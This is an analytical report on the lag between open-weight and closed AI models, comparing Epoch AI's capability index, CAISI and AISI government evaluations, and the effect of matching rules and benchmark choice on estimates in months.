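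The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models fell further behind. The October estimate averaged the gap over capability levels, while the May estimate averaged it over days and so includes time spent waiting for the next open release. Four months is also well within the October estimate's interval.

### The lag on 20 April 2026

Kimi K2.6 illustrates the effect of the matching rule. Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, and it became the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's data, with 151.6 points. The table lists the models that led the closed frontier from October 2025 until that day. The last column gives the lag if Kimi has caught up with that row's model but not with any later leader.

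| Leading closed model | Release date | ECI | Lead over Kimi K2.6 | Lag on 20 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.2 | −1.4 | 154 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 1.9 | 131 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | 2.6 | 75 days |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 4.3 | 61 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | 5.0 | 47 days |
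| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | 6.1 | none |

Under the strict rule, the first row applies. Kimi scored higher than GPT-5 Pro but lower than Gemini 3 Pro. It would last have beaten the closed leader on 17 November 2025, 154 days (about five months) earlier. Counting from GPT-5 Pro's release would give 195 days, but Epoch AI describes counting from the last date on which the closed leader was not better than the open model, and GPT-5 Pro led until Gemini 3 Pro came out.

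Kimi also beat some newer closed models, such as GPT-5.4 mini, which was only 34 days old and scored 148.7 points. But GPT-5.4 mini is a small model that never led the frontier, so beating it does not affect the lag.

Under the 5% rule, the answer depends on how often Kimi scores higher than each leader in the resamples. Epoch AI's published uncertainty ranges for individual models do not show this. Kimi's 90% range (148.4 to 159.3) mostly overlaps with Gemini 3 Pro's (150.8 to 161.4), but much of this uncertainty is shared. Even GPT-5, which defines 150 on the scale, has a range of 146.4 to 157.6, which suggests that the scores of recent models tend to rise and fall together across resamples. Comparing models within the same resample removes this shared movement and leaves only the uncertainty about the difference between them.

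If that difference follows a bell curve, Kimi wins in 5% of resamples when its deficit is about 1.64 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is between 1.2 and 1.5 points, Kimi would count as having caught up with Gemini 3 Pro but not GPT-5.2 Pro, and the lag would be 131 days. If it is between 1.6 and 2.6 points, Kimi would also count as having caught up with GPT-5.2 Pro, and the lag would be 75 days. A slightly larger uncertainty could therefore cut the lag by almost half even if no model's score changed. The drop is so large because GPT-5.2 Pro stayed in the lead for eight weeks.

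More uncertainty can only shorten the estimated lag under this rule. An open-weight model with few or inconsistent results counts as having caught up more easily than a thoroughly tested model with the same score. A failure to show that a closed model is better also doesn't establish that the two are equal.

The strict rule, by contrast, tends to overstate the lag. If an open-weight model is exactly as capable as the closed leader, chance will put its score below the leader's about half the time, and its lag is then measured from an earlier date. The closed leader also has the highest of many noisy scores, so its score is more likely to be too high than too low. The estimates of four and six months are therefore best read together, as the results of applying a lenient rule and a strict rule to the same data.

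Averaging over days smooths out large jumps in the gap. The best open-weight models before Kimi K2.6 scored below 150, which GPT-5 had reached on 7 August 2025, so on 19 April the lag under the strict rule was at least 256 days. It dropped to 154 days when Kimi K2.6 came out, then grew to 192 days by 28 May. The score gap changed on different dates from the lag, rising from 6.1 points on the day of Kimi's release to 7.8 points three days later, after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro.

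### Why the gap may be larger

When Edwards and Emberson published their estimate, they said it might be too low because closed developers withhold some of their strongest models, which the index therefore cannot cover. A copy of the article from 31 May contains only this reason. Epoch AI later added evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks.

A business choosing between products it can buy today is right to leave out unreleased models, but a government that wants to know how long it has before a new ability becomes downloadable may need to measure from when a laboratory first has that ability internally. Including every unreleased model would not shorten the lag, because a model does not count as open-weight until people can download its weights.

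The index can score a model that has no results on private benchmarks, and their absence can change the score. Suppose an open-weight model performs like a 150-point model on public benchmarks and like a 144-point model on private ones. If Epoch AI has both kinds of results and they carry equal weight, the model will score about 147. If it has only public results, the model will score 150, because the fit assumes the same level of performance on private benchmarks. At 14 points a year, the 3-point difference equals about two and a half months.

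Epoch AI's data include some private tests, such as WeirdML, so the index captures part of this weakness. How much it misses depends on which open-weight models have been run on those tests. Some results also come from developers, who may publish only their best ones. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running its own evaluations and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, both of which report good and bad results alike.

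### Later readings on the general index

On 1 September 2026, the best open-weight model was 5 ECI points behind the best closed one, according to Mozilla. That is less than the spring average of 8 points, but it is a single-day figure that depends on how recently each side had released a model. At a rate of 14 points a year, a 5-point gap is about four months of progress. By Epoch AI's rough rule for task length, it would also correspond to a twofold difference in time horizon, fairly close to the factor of 1.74 that Mozilla estimated from METR's data.

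Mozilla also reported a gap of three points at that time, but on the Intelligence Index.

The frontier seems to have kept roughly the same pace after May. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 23 October that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, which both had 166 points. GPT-5.5 Pro had taken the lead exactly six months earlier, and its score was 159 in the May data. A rise of at least 7 points in half a year fits the earlier rate of 14 a year, although refitting may have moved the scores somewhat between May and October.

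### Furniture assembly and hacking

Epoch AI has also measured the gap for particular skills. On its furniture-assembly test, open-weight models were about seven months behind closed ones. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on the test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months.

The test is small, which limits the precision of this lag estimate. If each of the 60 photographs counts as one question, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. The best score rose by about 5 points a month, so chance alone could easily shift a model's estimated lag by more than a month. The photographs also come from only three assembly projects, a narrow sample of spatial problems.

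Epoch AI measures hacking ability with a separate index, the Cyber ECI. It first built this index from about fifteen benchmarks to examine how much better Anthropic's Mythos Preview was than earlier models. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model writes exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. Many are not part of the general index, so a model can have a cyber score without a general one.

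*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry and Jaeho Lee, October 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on this scale, scoring about as high as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. This is close to the gap of 4 to 7 months that AISI had found with its own tests and an earlier GLM model.

A model that far behind can still be dangerous. Later that month, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did so for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The lag measures how long attackers waited for a downloadable model this capable, but not whether such a model is capable enough for an attack.

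### One average for many skills

Comparing the cyber lag of 6 to 7 months with the general lag of four months does not show that open-weight models are especially weak at hacking. The four months come from the lenient matching rule, and the strict rule gives six months for the same period. The general estimate also covers January to May, while the cyber result is from October. The 5-point gap in September is better evidence of a difference, since it converts to about four months without any allowance for noise, but it comes from a single day.

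Differences between skills can nevertheless be large. Epoch AI calculates separate scores for areas such as mathematics and software engineering on the same scale as the general index. In its example, a model scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. Those 5 points correspond to more than four months of progress at the frontier's usual pace, as long as the average lag that Epoch AI reported in May.

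The best open-weight model may also differ from one skill to another. For example, one open-weight model might be 3 months behind closed models in coding and 9 months behind in hacking, while another is 9 months behind in coding and 3 in hacking. Using the best open-weight model for each skill gives a gap of only 3 months in both, but a company that can run only one of the two models will be 9 months behind in one skill. A general index that weights the skills equally would put each model about 6 months behind, assuming closed models improve at the same rate in both skills.

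## Tests run by the US and UK governments

Two government institutes, CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain, run their own tests. This makes their scores easier to compare across models than those in Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many testers who don't all use the same settings. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind closed models and GLM-5.2 was six months behind, based on tests in several subjects. AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months, but only for hacking.

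### CAISI's tests in 2025

President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and CAISI published its first results on 30 September 2025. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), this was the first time a government agency had published a comprehensive comparison of DeepSeek's models with the most advanced American ones.

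CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It ran the DeepSeek weights itself instead of using the company's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. It solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

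CAISI did not convert these differences into months. In December 2025 it published an evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which also gave no estimate of the lag but included scores for most of the same models.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 (closed) | Opus 4 (closed) | gpt-oss (open) | V3.1 (open) | Kimi K2 Thinking (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | hacking | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
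| Cybench | hacking | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | software | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU | knowledge | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA | science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 | mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

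CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release on 6 November 2025, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. It scored below Opus 4, which was then more than five months old, on all three hacking and software tests, but above GPT-5 on SMT 2025, a set of school competition problems.

CAISI framed both evaluations as comparisons between countries, which is different from comparing open and closed models. OpenAI's gpt-oss is American and open-weight, and it beat DeepSeek V3.1 on both hacking tests. On Cybench, GPT-5 led V3.1 by 33.5 points but led gpt-oss by only 24. Treating the American lead over DeepSeek as the lead of closed models over open-weight ones would therefore overstate it by almost ten points on that test.

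### Nine benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI first expressed the gap as a number of months on 1 May 2026, a week after DeepSeek released V4 Pro. It tested the model on nine benchmarks in five domains. Two of the benchmarks are not public: PortBench, which CAISI built, and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2. CTF-Archive-Diamond, also built by CAISI, has 285 hacking puzzles from a university training site. FrontierScience contains olympiad problems and doctoral-level research tasks, and the three mathematics tests come from competitions for school students.

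| Domain | Benchmark | Weight | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 20% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 10% | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 10% | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 10% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 10% | 90% | 91% | 96% |
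| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 20% | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 6.7% | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 6.7% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 6.7% | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| **Rating** | | | **800** | **999** | **1260** |

CAISI weighted the domains equally, and the table divides each domain's weight evenly among its benchmarks, counting only these nine tests. The full calculation also used older benchmarks, 16 in all, to place 35 models on one scale.

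CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and the longest reasoning setting. This avoided the outside hosting companies whose setup mistakes may weaken open-weight models in other private tests. To check its own setup, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA Diamond. That check would catch a serious fault, but because GPQA Diamond is multiple-choice, it could miss a fault that appears only in long tasks with hundreds of commands and results. V4 Pro did worst on tests that include such tasks.

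For the long tasks, every model worked inside the same simple program, which let it reason, run a command, read the result and continue. CAISI limited each attempt at a CTF-Archive or PortBench task to one million "weighted tokens", and each SWE-bench Verified attempt to 500,000. Each token the model writes counts in full. Each token it reads counts 2% every time it is read, plus 23% the first time. For example, a model that writes 400,000 tokens and reads one million new ones reaches the one-million limit when its total reading, including repeats, comes to 18.5 million tokens. The limit is the same for every model, but it can disadvantage a model that needs more text to reach the same answer.

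### From 460 points to eight months

GPT-5.5's rating is 460 points higher than V4 Pro's. On CAISI's scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so the difference corresponds to

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

times the odds. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about 93%. Each rating has a 95% confidence interval of 28 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the true difference is probably between 420 and 500 points, or 11 to 18 times the odds. Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro by 199 points, which is about three times the odds.

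A factor of 14 seems too large for the scores in the table. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, GPT-5.5's odds are 71 to 29 and V4 Pro's are 32 to 68, a factor of about five. On PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, the factor is about four and a half. The main reason is that the factor of 14 applies to a single task, while a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose both models solve a third of a benchmark's tasks every time and fail another third every time. If V4 Pro solves half of the remaining third and GPT-5.5 solves 93% of it, their totals will be 50% and 64%, and their odds will differ by less than a factor of two.

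CAISI converted the ratings into a lag in months in two ways. First, it matched V4 Pro with an older model of similar ability, GPT-5, which OpenAI had released on 7 August 2025, eight and a half months before V4 Pro. Second, it fitted a straight line to the ratings of each country's successive top-rated models. The American line reaches a given rating roughly eight months before the Chinese one. The second method depends less on any single match, but it estimates the usual gap between the two countries, not just V4 Pro's.

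OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 one day before V4 Pro widened the score gap but not the lag. The choice of tests can change the lag by far more than the statistical error in V4 Pro's rating. An error of 28 points would change it by less than a month, since the rating rose by about 200 points in the six months between the releases of GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, or about 33 points a month.

### DeepSeek's own results

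On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out 11 and 7 weeks earlier, so CAISI read these results as implying a lag of about two months.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek's own report puts V4 about 3 to 6 months behind the frontier and compares its reasoning and agentic performance with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Those models were four to five months old. DeepSeek's estimate of the gap therefore differs from CAISI's by two to five months.

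Most of CAISI's longer lag comes from three benchmarks. V4 Pro scored 14 points below Opus 4.6 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, 16 below on PortBench and 17 below on ARC-AGI-2. It scored higher than Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests, one point lower on GPQA Diamond and five points lower on SWE-bench Verified.

The three benchmarks carry half the weight in the table, but their real influence is probably greater. In the formula that CAISI uses, a task provides the most information about a model's ability when the model has a 50% chance of solving it. The information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% but only 0.03 when p is 97%, which is about V4 Pro's score on the nearly saturated mathematics tests.

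DeepSeek did not report results for any of the three tests. Secret questions cannot explain all of V4 Pro's poor results, because CAISI describes CTF-Archive as a public benchmark. DeepSeek may have trained on tasks like those in the tests it did report, or it may have chosen tests that suited its model. Either would make the two-month figure too low.

CAISI's presentation also exaggerates the contrast. One half of its chart shows the tests that DeepSeek selected, on which V4 Pro roughly matched the American models. The other half shows only the tests from CAISI's own suite on which V4 Pro fell behind. The rating of 800 is fairer than the chart because it includes the tests on which V4 Pro did well.

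### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall ability similar to GPT-5.2's. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so the lag was about six months. Cloutier and colleagues used four different tests, which measured how well models work as agents, and also found that GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

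In hacking, CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, which was a little over four months old. It based this comparison on a separate scale fitted only to hacking tests.

GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, against 60% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.7% for Opus 4.8. Z.ai had described its coding ability as between that of Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7, which is newer than 4.6. The standard error of GLM-5.2's score is 4.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 18-point gap with Opus 4.6. On the public SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 was only about four points behind Opus 4.6.

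The fall in the estimated gap from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2 is poor evidence of progress by open-weight models, because the two models have very similar scores on most of the tests they share.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (estimated) | 39.3% |
| PortBench | 43.8% | 41.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.6% | 75.3% |
| FrontierScience | 73.5% | 74.5% |
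| GPQA Diamond | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 98.6% |
| PUMaC 2024 | 96.4% | 95.5% |
| SMT 2025 | 95.7% | 97.8% |

Only the hacking scores differ by much more than two points, and CAISI had estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from part of the benchmark. CAISI also changed the set of tests, adding ExploitBench, another hacking benchmark, and dropping ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points. All 15 benchmarks behind the July ratings belong to the four domains other than ARC-AGI-2's. Without an ARC-AGI-2 result for GLM-5.2, it is unclear whether the model would have matched GPT-5.2 on the May tests.

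### Objections to CAISI's tests

Eric Hartford, who discloses that he makes and promotes open models, called CAISI's September 2025 report a "political hit piece". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he objects that CAISI relied partly on private benchmarks, whose results outsiders cannot reproduce, and he regards the report as industrial policy presented as an evaluation.

The complaint about secrecy applies only to PortBench, which has a tenth of the weight in the V4 Pro evaluation. Seven of the other eight benchmarks are public, and the ARC Prize Foundation, not CAISI, controls the private questions of the eighth, ARC-AGI-2. CAISI said in May that it would publish an in-depth description of PortBench, but its July report contained only two sentences about it. Outsiders need more detail to judge whether its tasks happen to suit American models, though publishing all the questions would defeat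 the purpose of a private test.

CAISI publishes its settings, its token limits and the uncertainty of its scores. It also says that it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick tests after seeing V4 Pro's results. The selection could still be biased, because a tester may already know which subjects American models are good at. CAISI has not said when it made the commitment or whether anyone outside CAISI could confirm it.

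The US government has a clear interest in the result. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the September report with the words "American AI dominates". The congressman Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped the report would win support for banning DeepSeek on government devices. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) notes that the tests left out DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek had released V3.2 the same week as the report, too late for CAISI to include it.

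Lutnick's statement was political, but that doesn't make CAISI's scores wrong. Hartford says DeepSeek's models did "slightly worse on certain benchmarks", but the best closed model led V3.1 by 30 points on one hacking test and by 33.5 on the other. He also says CAISI didn't compare them with other open models, but one of the four American models in the report was gpt-oss, which is open.

Some of CAISI's later findings favoured Chinese developers. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in May 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, its closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's methods also suggest that it was not trying to make GLM-5.2 look bad. In the mathematics tests, it used a prompt written by Z.ai, without which scores were 5 to 10% lower. It also ran the same compressed version of the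 model that Z.ai appears to offer its own customers, and reproduced two of the company's published results.

The choice of domains is harder to defend, because no choice is neutral. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of the newsletter Interconnects, Brand and Lambert (2026) attribute V4 Pro's large deficit to the same three benchmarks. They point out that CAISI ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond on V4 Pro and extrapolated the rest, and that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

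The scoring method probably makes little difference to the gap. CAISI's scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are both about six points below the official ones, so V4 Pro's score is probably low by a similar amount. The extrapolation is a bigger concern, because V4 Pro's entire hacking score in the table comes from it and hacking has a fifth of the weight. CAISI marks the score as an estimate. The method is reasonable, since other models' results show how hard each missing task is, but it assumes that tasks that are hard for other models are also hard for V4 Pro.

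The gap between the models depends on which domains are included. In a simple average of the five domain scores, Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro by 7.7 points and GPT-5.5 leads it by 20. Without hacking and abstract reasoning, those leads fall to 2.4 and 9 points. CAISI weights domains equally so that a domain with three benchmarks doesn't count three times as much as a domain with one, but this doesn't determine which domains belong in the average. A company that wants help with science problems has little reason to care about a deficit in hacking, and it can make its own comparison because CAISI publishes every score.

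Brand and Lambert also criticise the simple program in which the models work. Developers train their models to use more elaborate tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and programmers use those tools in practice. CAISI gives every model the same program, but a program that suits none of them may still hold some back more than others. This could make the measured gap too large or too small. AISI, which did not tune its tests to individual models, thinks it slightly underestimated the best that open-weight models can do. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work even though Kimi K3 scored higher in their tests, partly because of the tools Anthropic has built around its models. Brand thinks the best open-weight models are closer to the closed ones in real performance than Lambert does.

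### AISI's comparison of hacking ability

AISI provides a partial check on CAISI because it works for a different government and has its own hacking tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 used outside data to estimate the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. In July 2026 AISI published its first analysis of the gap based on its own tests, covering two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

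One part of the analysis uses 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need: 18 for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and AISI compared the models' average success rates.

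The other part uses simulated computer networks, in which a model has to plan and carry out a long attack without help. AISI gives detailed results for a network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

| Open-weight model | Match on the short tasks | Match on The Last Ones |
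|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5, 5 months older | none; below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

The range of 4 to 7 months comes from GLM-5.2, with the short tasks at the lower end and the simulated network at the upper end. The range understates V4 Pro's lag on the network, which must be more than 7 months. V4 Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already 7 months old and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new.

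AISI has more confidence in the short tasks than in the simulated networks, mainly because it has many tasks and only a few networks. Results on a network are also harder to interpret. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked the security knowledge for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan.

That is a good reason to prefer the short tasks as a measure of hacking skill. It matters less for predicting when a downloadable model will be able to carry out a whole attack, because either weakness would stop the model. The longer lag may be more relevant to that prediction, although there is less evidence for it.

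The match between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 on the short tasks seems fairly reliable. It holds at all four levels of difficulty, though the top level, expert, has only eight tasks, so a single task changes the score there by 12.5 percentage points. AISI also repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. CAISI had also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, using other hacking tests.

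AISI contrasts its estimate of 4 to 7 months with a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It chose the 70 tasks because it had used them in earlier years, so its comparison, unlike CAISI's, is not affected by a change of tests. But AISI did the earlier tests internally and has not published the individual results. The 2026 range also depends on two models, and only one of them lagged by seven months or less on the simulated network.

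### Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI jointly ran a smaller set of tests on Kimi K3 before Moonshot released its weights, and published the results on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's launch. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 but well below the newest closed models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, average |
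|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| The Last Ones, steps completed out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Shen (2026) notes in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes did not name the leading models. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, each with several levels of success. The leading models reached the highest level on an average of 20 tasks, and Kimi K3 reached it on none.

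Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones than its average suggests. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. Kimi K3's other nine attempts averaged about 15 steps. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

UK AISI and CAISI did not say how many months Kimi K3 lags behind closed models, and an exact figure would be hard to defend. They could run only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. Kimi K3's overall hacking rating is based only on ExploitBench, so the rating's confidence interval is wider than those for the other models.

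The earlier GLM-5.2 report can be used to estimate a rough minimum for the lag. GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench in that report, compared with Kimi K3's 32% in the joint one. GPT-5.5 was three months old when Moonshot was due to release Kimi K3's weights, so the lag on this benchmark was at least three months. The two reports' scores are not perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the earlier report and 24% in the joint one. But that 2.6-point discrepancy is too small to explain the gap of about 9 points between Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5.

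## Did the gap narrow with DeepSeek-R1 and later Chinese models?

DeepSeek released the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025. It was the first open-weight reasoning model to come close to OpenAI's o1. Only some of the published series support the view, held by many investors and commentators, that the gap had suddenly closed. The series also disagree about whether later Chinese models have narrowed it.

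R1's lag depends partly on which version of o1 it matched. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and the full version in early December. In January 2025 Epoch AI described R1 as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. If R1 equalled the full version, DeepSeek was less than seven weeks behind. But Raschka and the 2026 study of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, both count from the preview, which makes the lag 130 days.

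Cloutier and colleagues rate R1 lower, placing it 12.1 points behind o1-preview, the first closed reasoning model, on their combined score. Open-weight models caught up with o1-preview only in May 2025, when DeepSeek released R1-0528, eight and a half months after o1-preview came out.

### How R1 came to look like a breakthrough

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Kimi K3* (2026) that R1 was impressive but not very surprising, and that a run of coincidences made it a shock. People compared a widely circulated cost of six million dollars with the entire budgets of OpenAI and Anthropic, but that figure covered only the computing for V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1. The real difference was smaller, though still large. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and a speculative estimate for o1 is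 ten times as many.

DeepSeek also offered a free app that displayed the model's reasoning, which users had not seen before. Users tended to try it on the tasks it did best. R1 also benefited from its timing, because several American releases followed soon afterwards. Mowshowitz says it was clear within two weeks that the American companies were still ahead. He puts R1 roughly eight months behind overall, though faster on some key points. He doesn't show how he arrived at eight months.

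R1 was also a bigger change for Chinese models than for open-weight models as a whole. *How far behind are open models?* repeated its analysis with Chinese models only and found a notably longer lag before July 2024 than in its main analysis. The best open-weight models of that time mostly came from Meta, so the later catch-up was much steeper for Chinese models than for open-weight models from all countries.

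Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Those figures include closed Chinese models, so they can't be used to extend a series on open-weight models.

### Seven series through time

A trend is meaningful only within one series, because changing the tests or the matching rule can shift the estimated gap by months. The table lists each series separately.

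| Series | Start | End | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How far behind are open models?*, 17 benchmarks | shortest lag, around R1 (January 2025) | 8–10 months on private tests, 4–6 on public ones (spring 2026) | wider |
| AI Index 2026, Arena ratings | 7 points (August 2024) | 49 points (March 2026) | wider |
| Epoch AI, ECI | 3 months (average, January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (average, January to May 2026) | slightly wider |
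| Bulatov, Intelligence Index | 9.8 months (DeepSeek V3, December 2024) | 3.4 months (GLM-5.2, June 2026) | narrower |
| Raschka, Progress Index | 71 days (Llama 3.1, July 2024) | 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026) | little change overall, but 130 days at R1 |
| AISI, hacking tasks | 6–10 months (models from January to September 2025) | 4–7 months (two models from 2026) | narrower |
| Cloutier and colleagues, time to match an era's first closed models | 8.5 months (reasoning era) | 4.8 and 6 months (agentic era) | shorter |

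Four of the series have separate readings from before and after R1, and they are evenly split on whether the gap narrowed. On Arena, the best open-weight model was 7 points behind in August 2024 and 5 points behind in February 2025, so open-weight models had nearly caught up before R1. On the Progress Index, R1's lag at release was almost two months longer than Llama 3.1's. But in Bulatov's series the lag peaked just before R1 and then fell, and in the study of 17 benchmarks the gap was smallest around R1's release.

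OpenAI's o1 explains much of this conflict. Llama 3.1 came out when the closed frontier had barely moved beyond GPT-4. Cloutier and colleagues attribute that pause to OpenAI's having built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster more than to be smarter. The o1 preview then raised the frontier sharply. V3, which was not a reasoning model, came out three months later and compared badly with it. R1, released only a month after V3, was a leap over it, but recovered only part of the ground that open-weight models had lost to o1 since Llama 3.1.

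The series also disagree about the period since R1. The seven are not all independent, because Bulatov and Raschka both use Artificial Analysis's results, and the ECI and the study of 17 benchmarks share much of Epoch AI's data. The two series based on Artificial Analysis's results show a shorter lag in 2026 than around the turn of 2025, while the two based on Epoch AI's data do not. Some of the disagreement therefore probably comes from the choice of tests.

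The series also differ partly because they end at different times. The three that show a widening gap all stop by May 2026, before Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and Moonshot released Kimi K3. The others run to June or later. End dates can't explain all of the difference, since Bulatov's shortest lag, 2.2 months, dates from April.

AISI's comparison is the best evidence that the gap really narrowed, because it uses tasks that AISI had already been running in earlier years. But it covers only hacking. Barry's October estimate of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 comes from a different set of tests, so it doesn't show that the lag in hacking had grown again.

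The lag in months can also shrink while the difference in ability stays the same, because the frontier has risen more than twice as fast on the ECI since reasoning models appeared. A 5-point deficit equals ten months of progress at the old rate and a little over four at the new one. Mowshowitz similarly argues that the lag AISI found has shrunk in months, but that progress per month is now so much faster that the difference in progress is about the same.

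### The release cycle

Mowshowitz lists ten events between R1 and Kimi K3 that could have set off another panic like the one that followed R1, including the releases of Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.1 and GLM-5.2. Lambert (2026) gives a lower count. He wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* in February that every four to six months a new open-weight model revives the claim that open models are catching up, as GLM-5 had just done. Although Lambert is a prominent advocate of open models, he thought the claim was overblown and the gap was steady at about six months.

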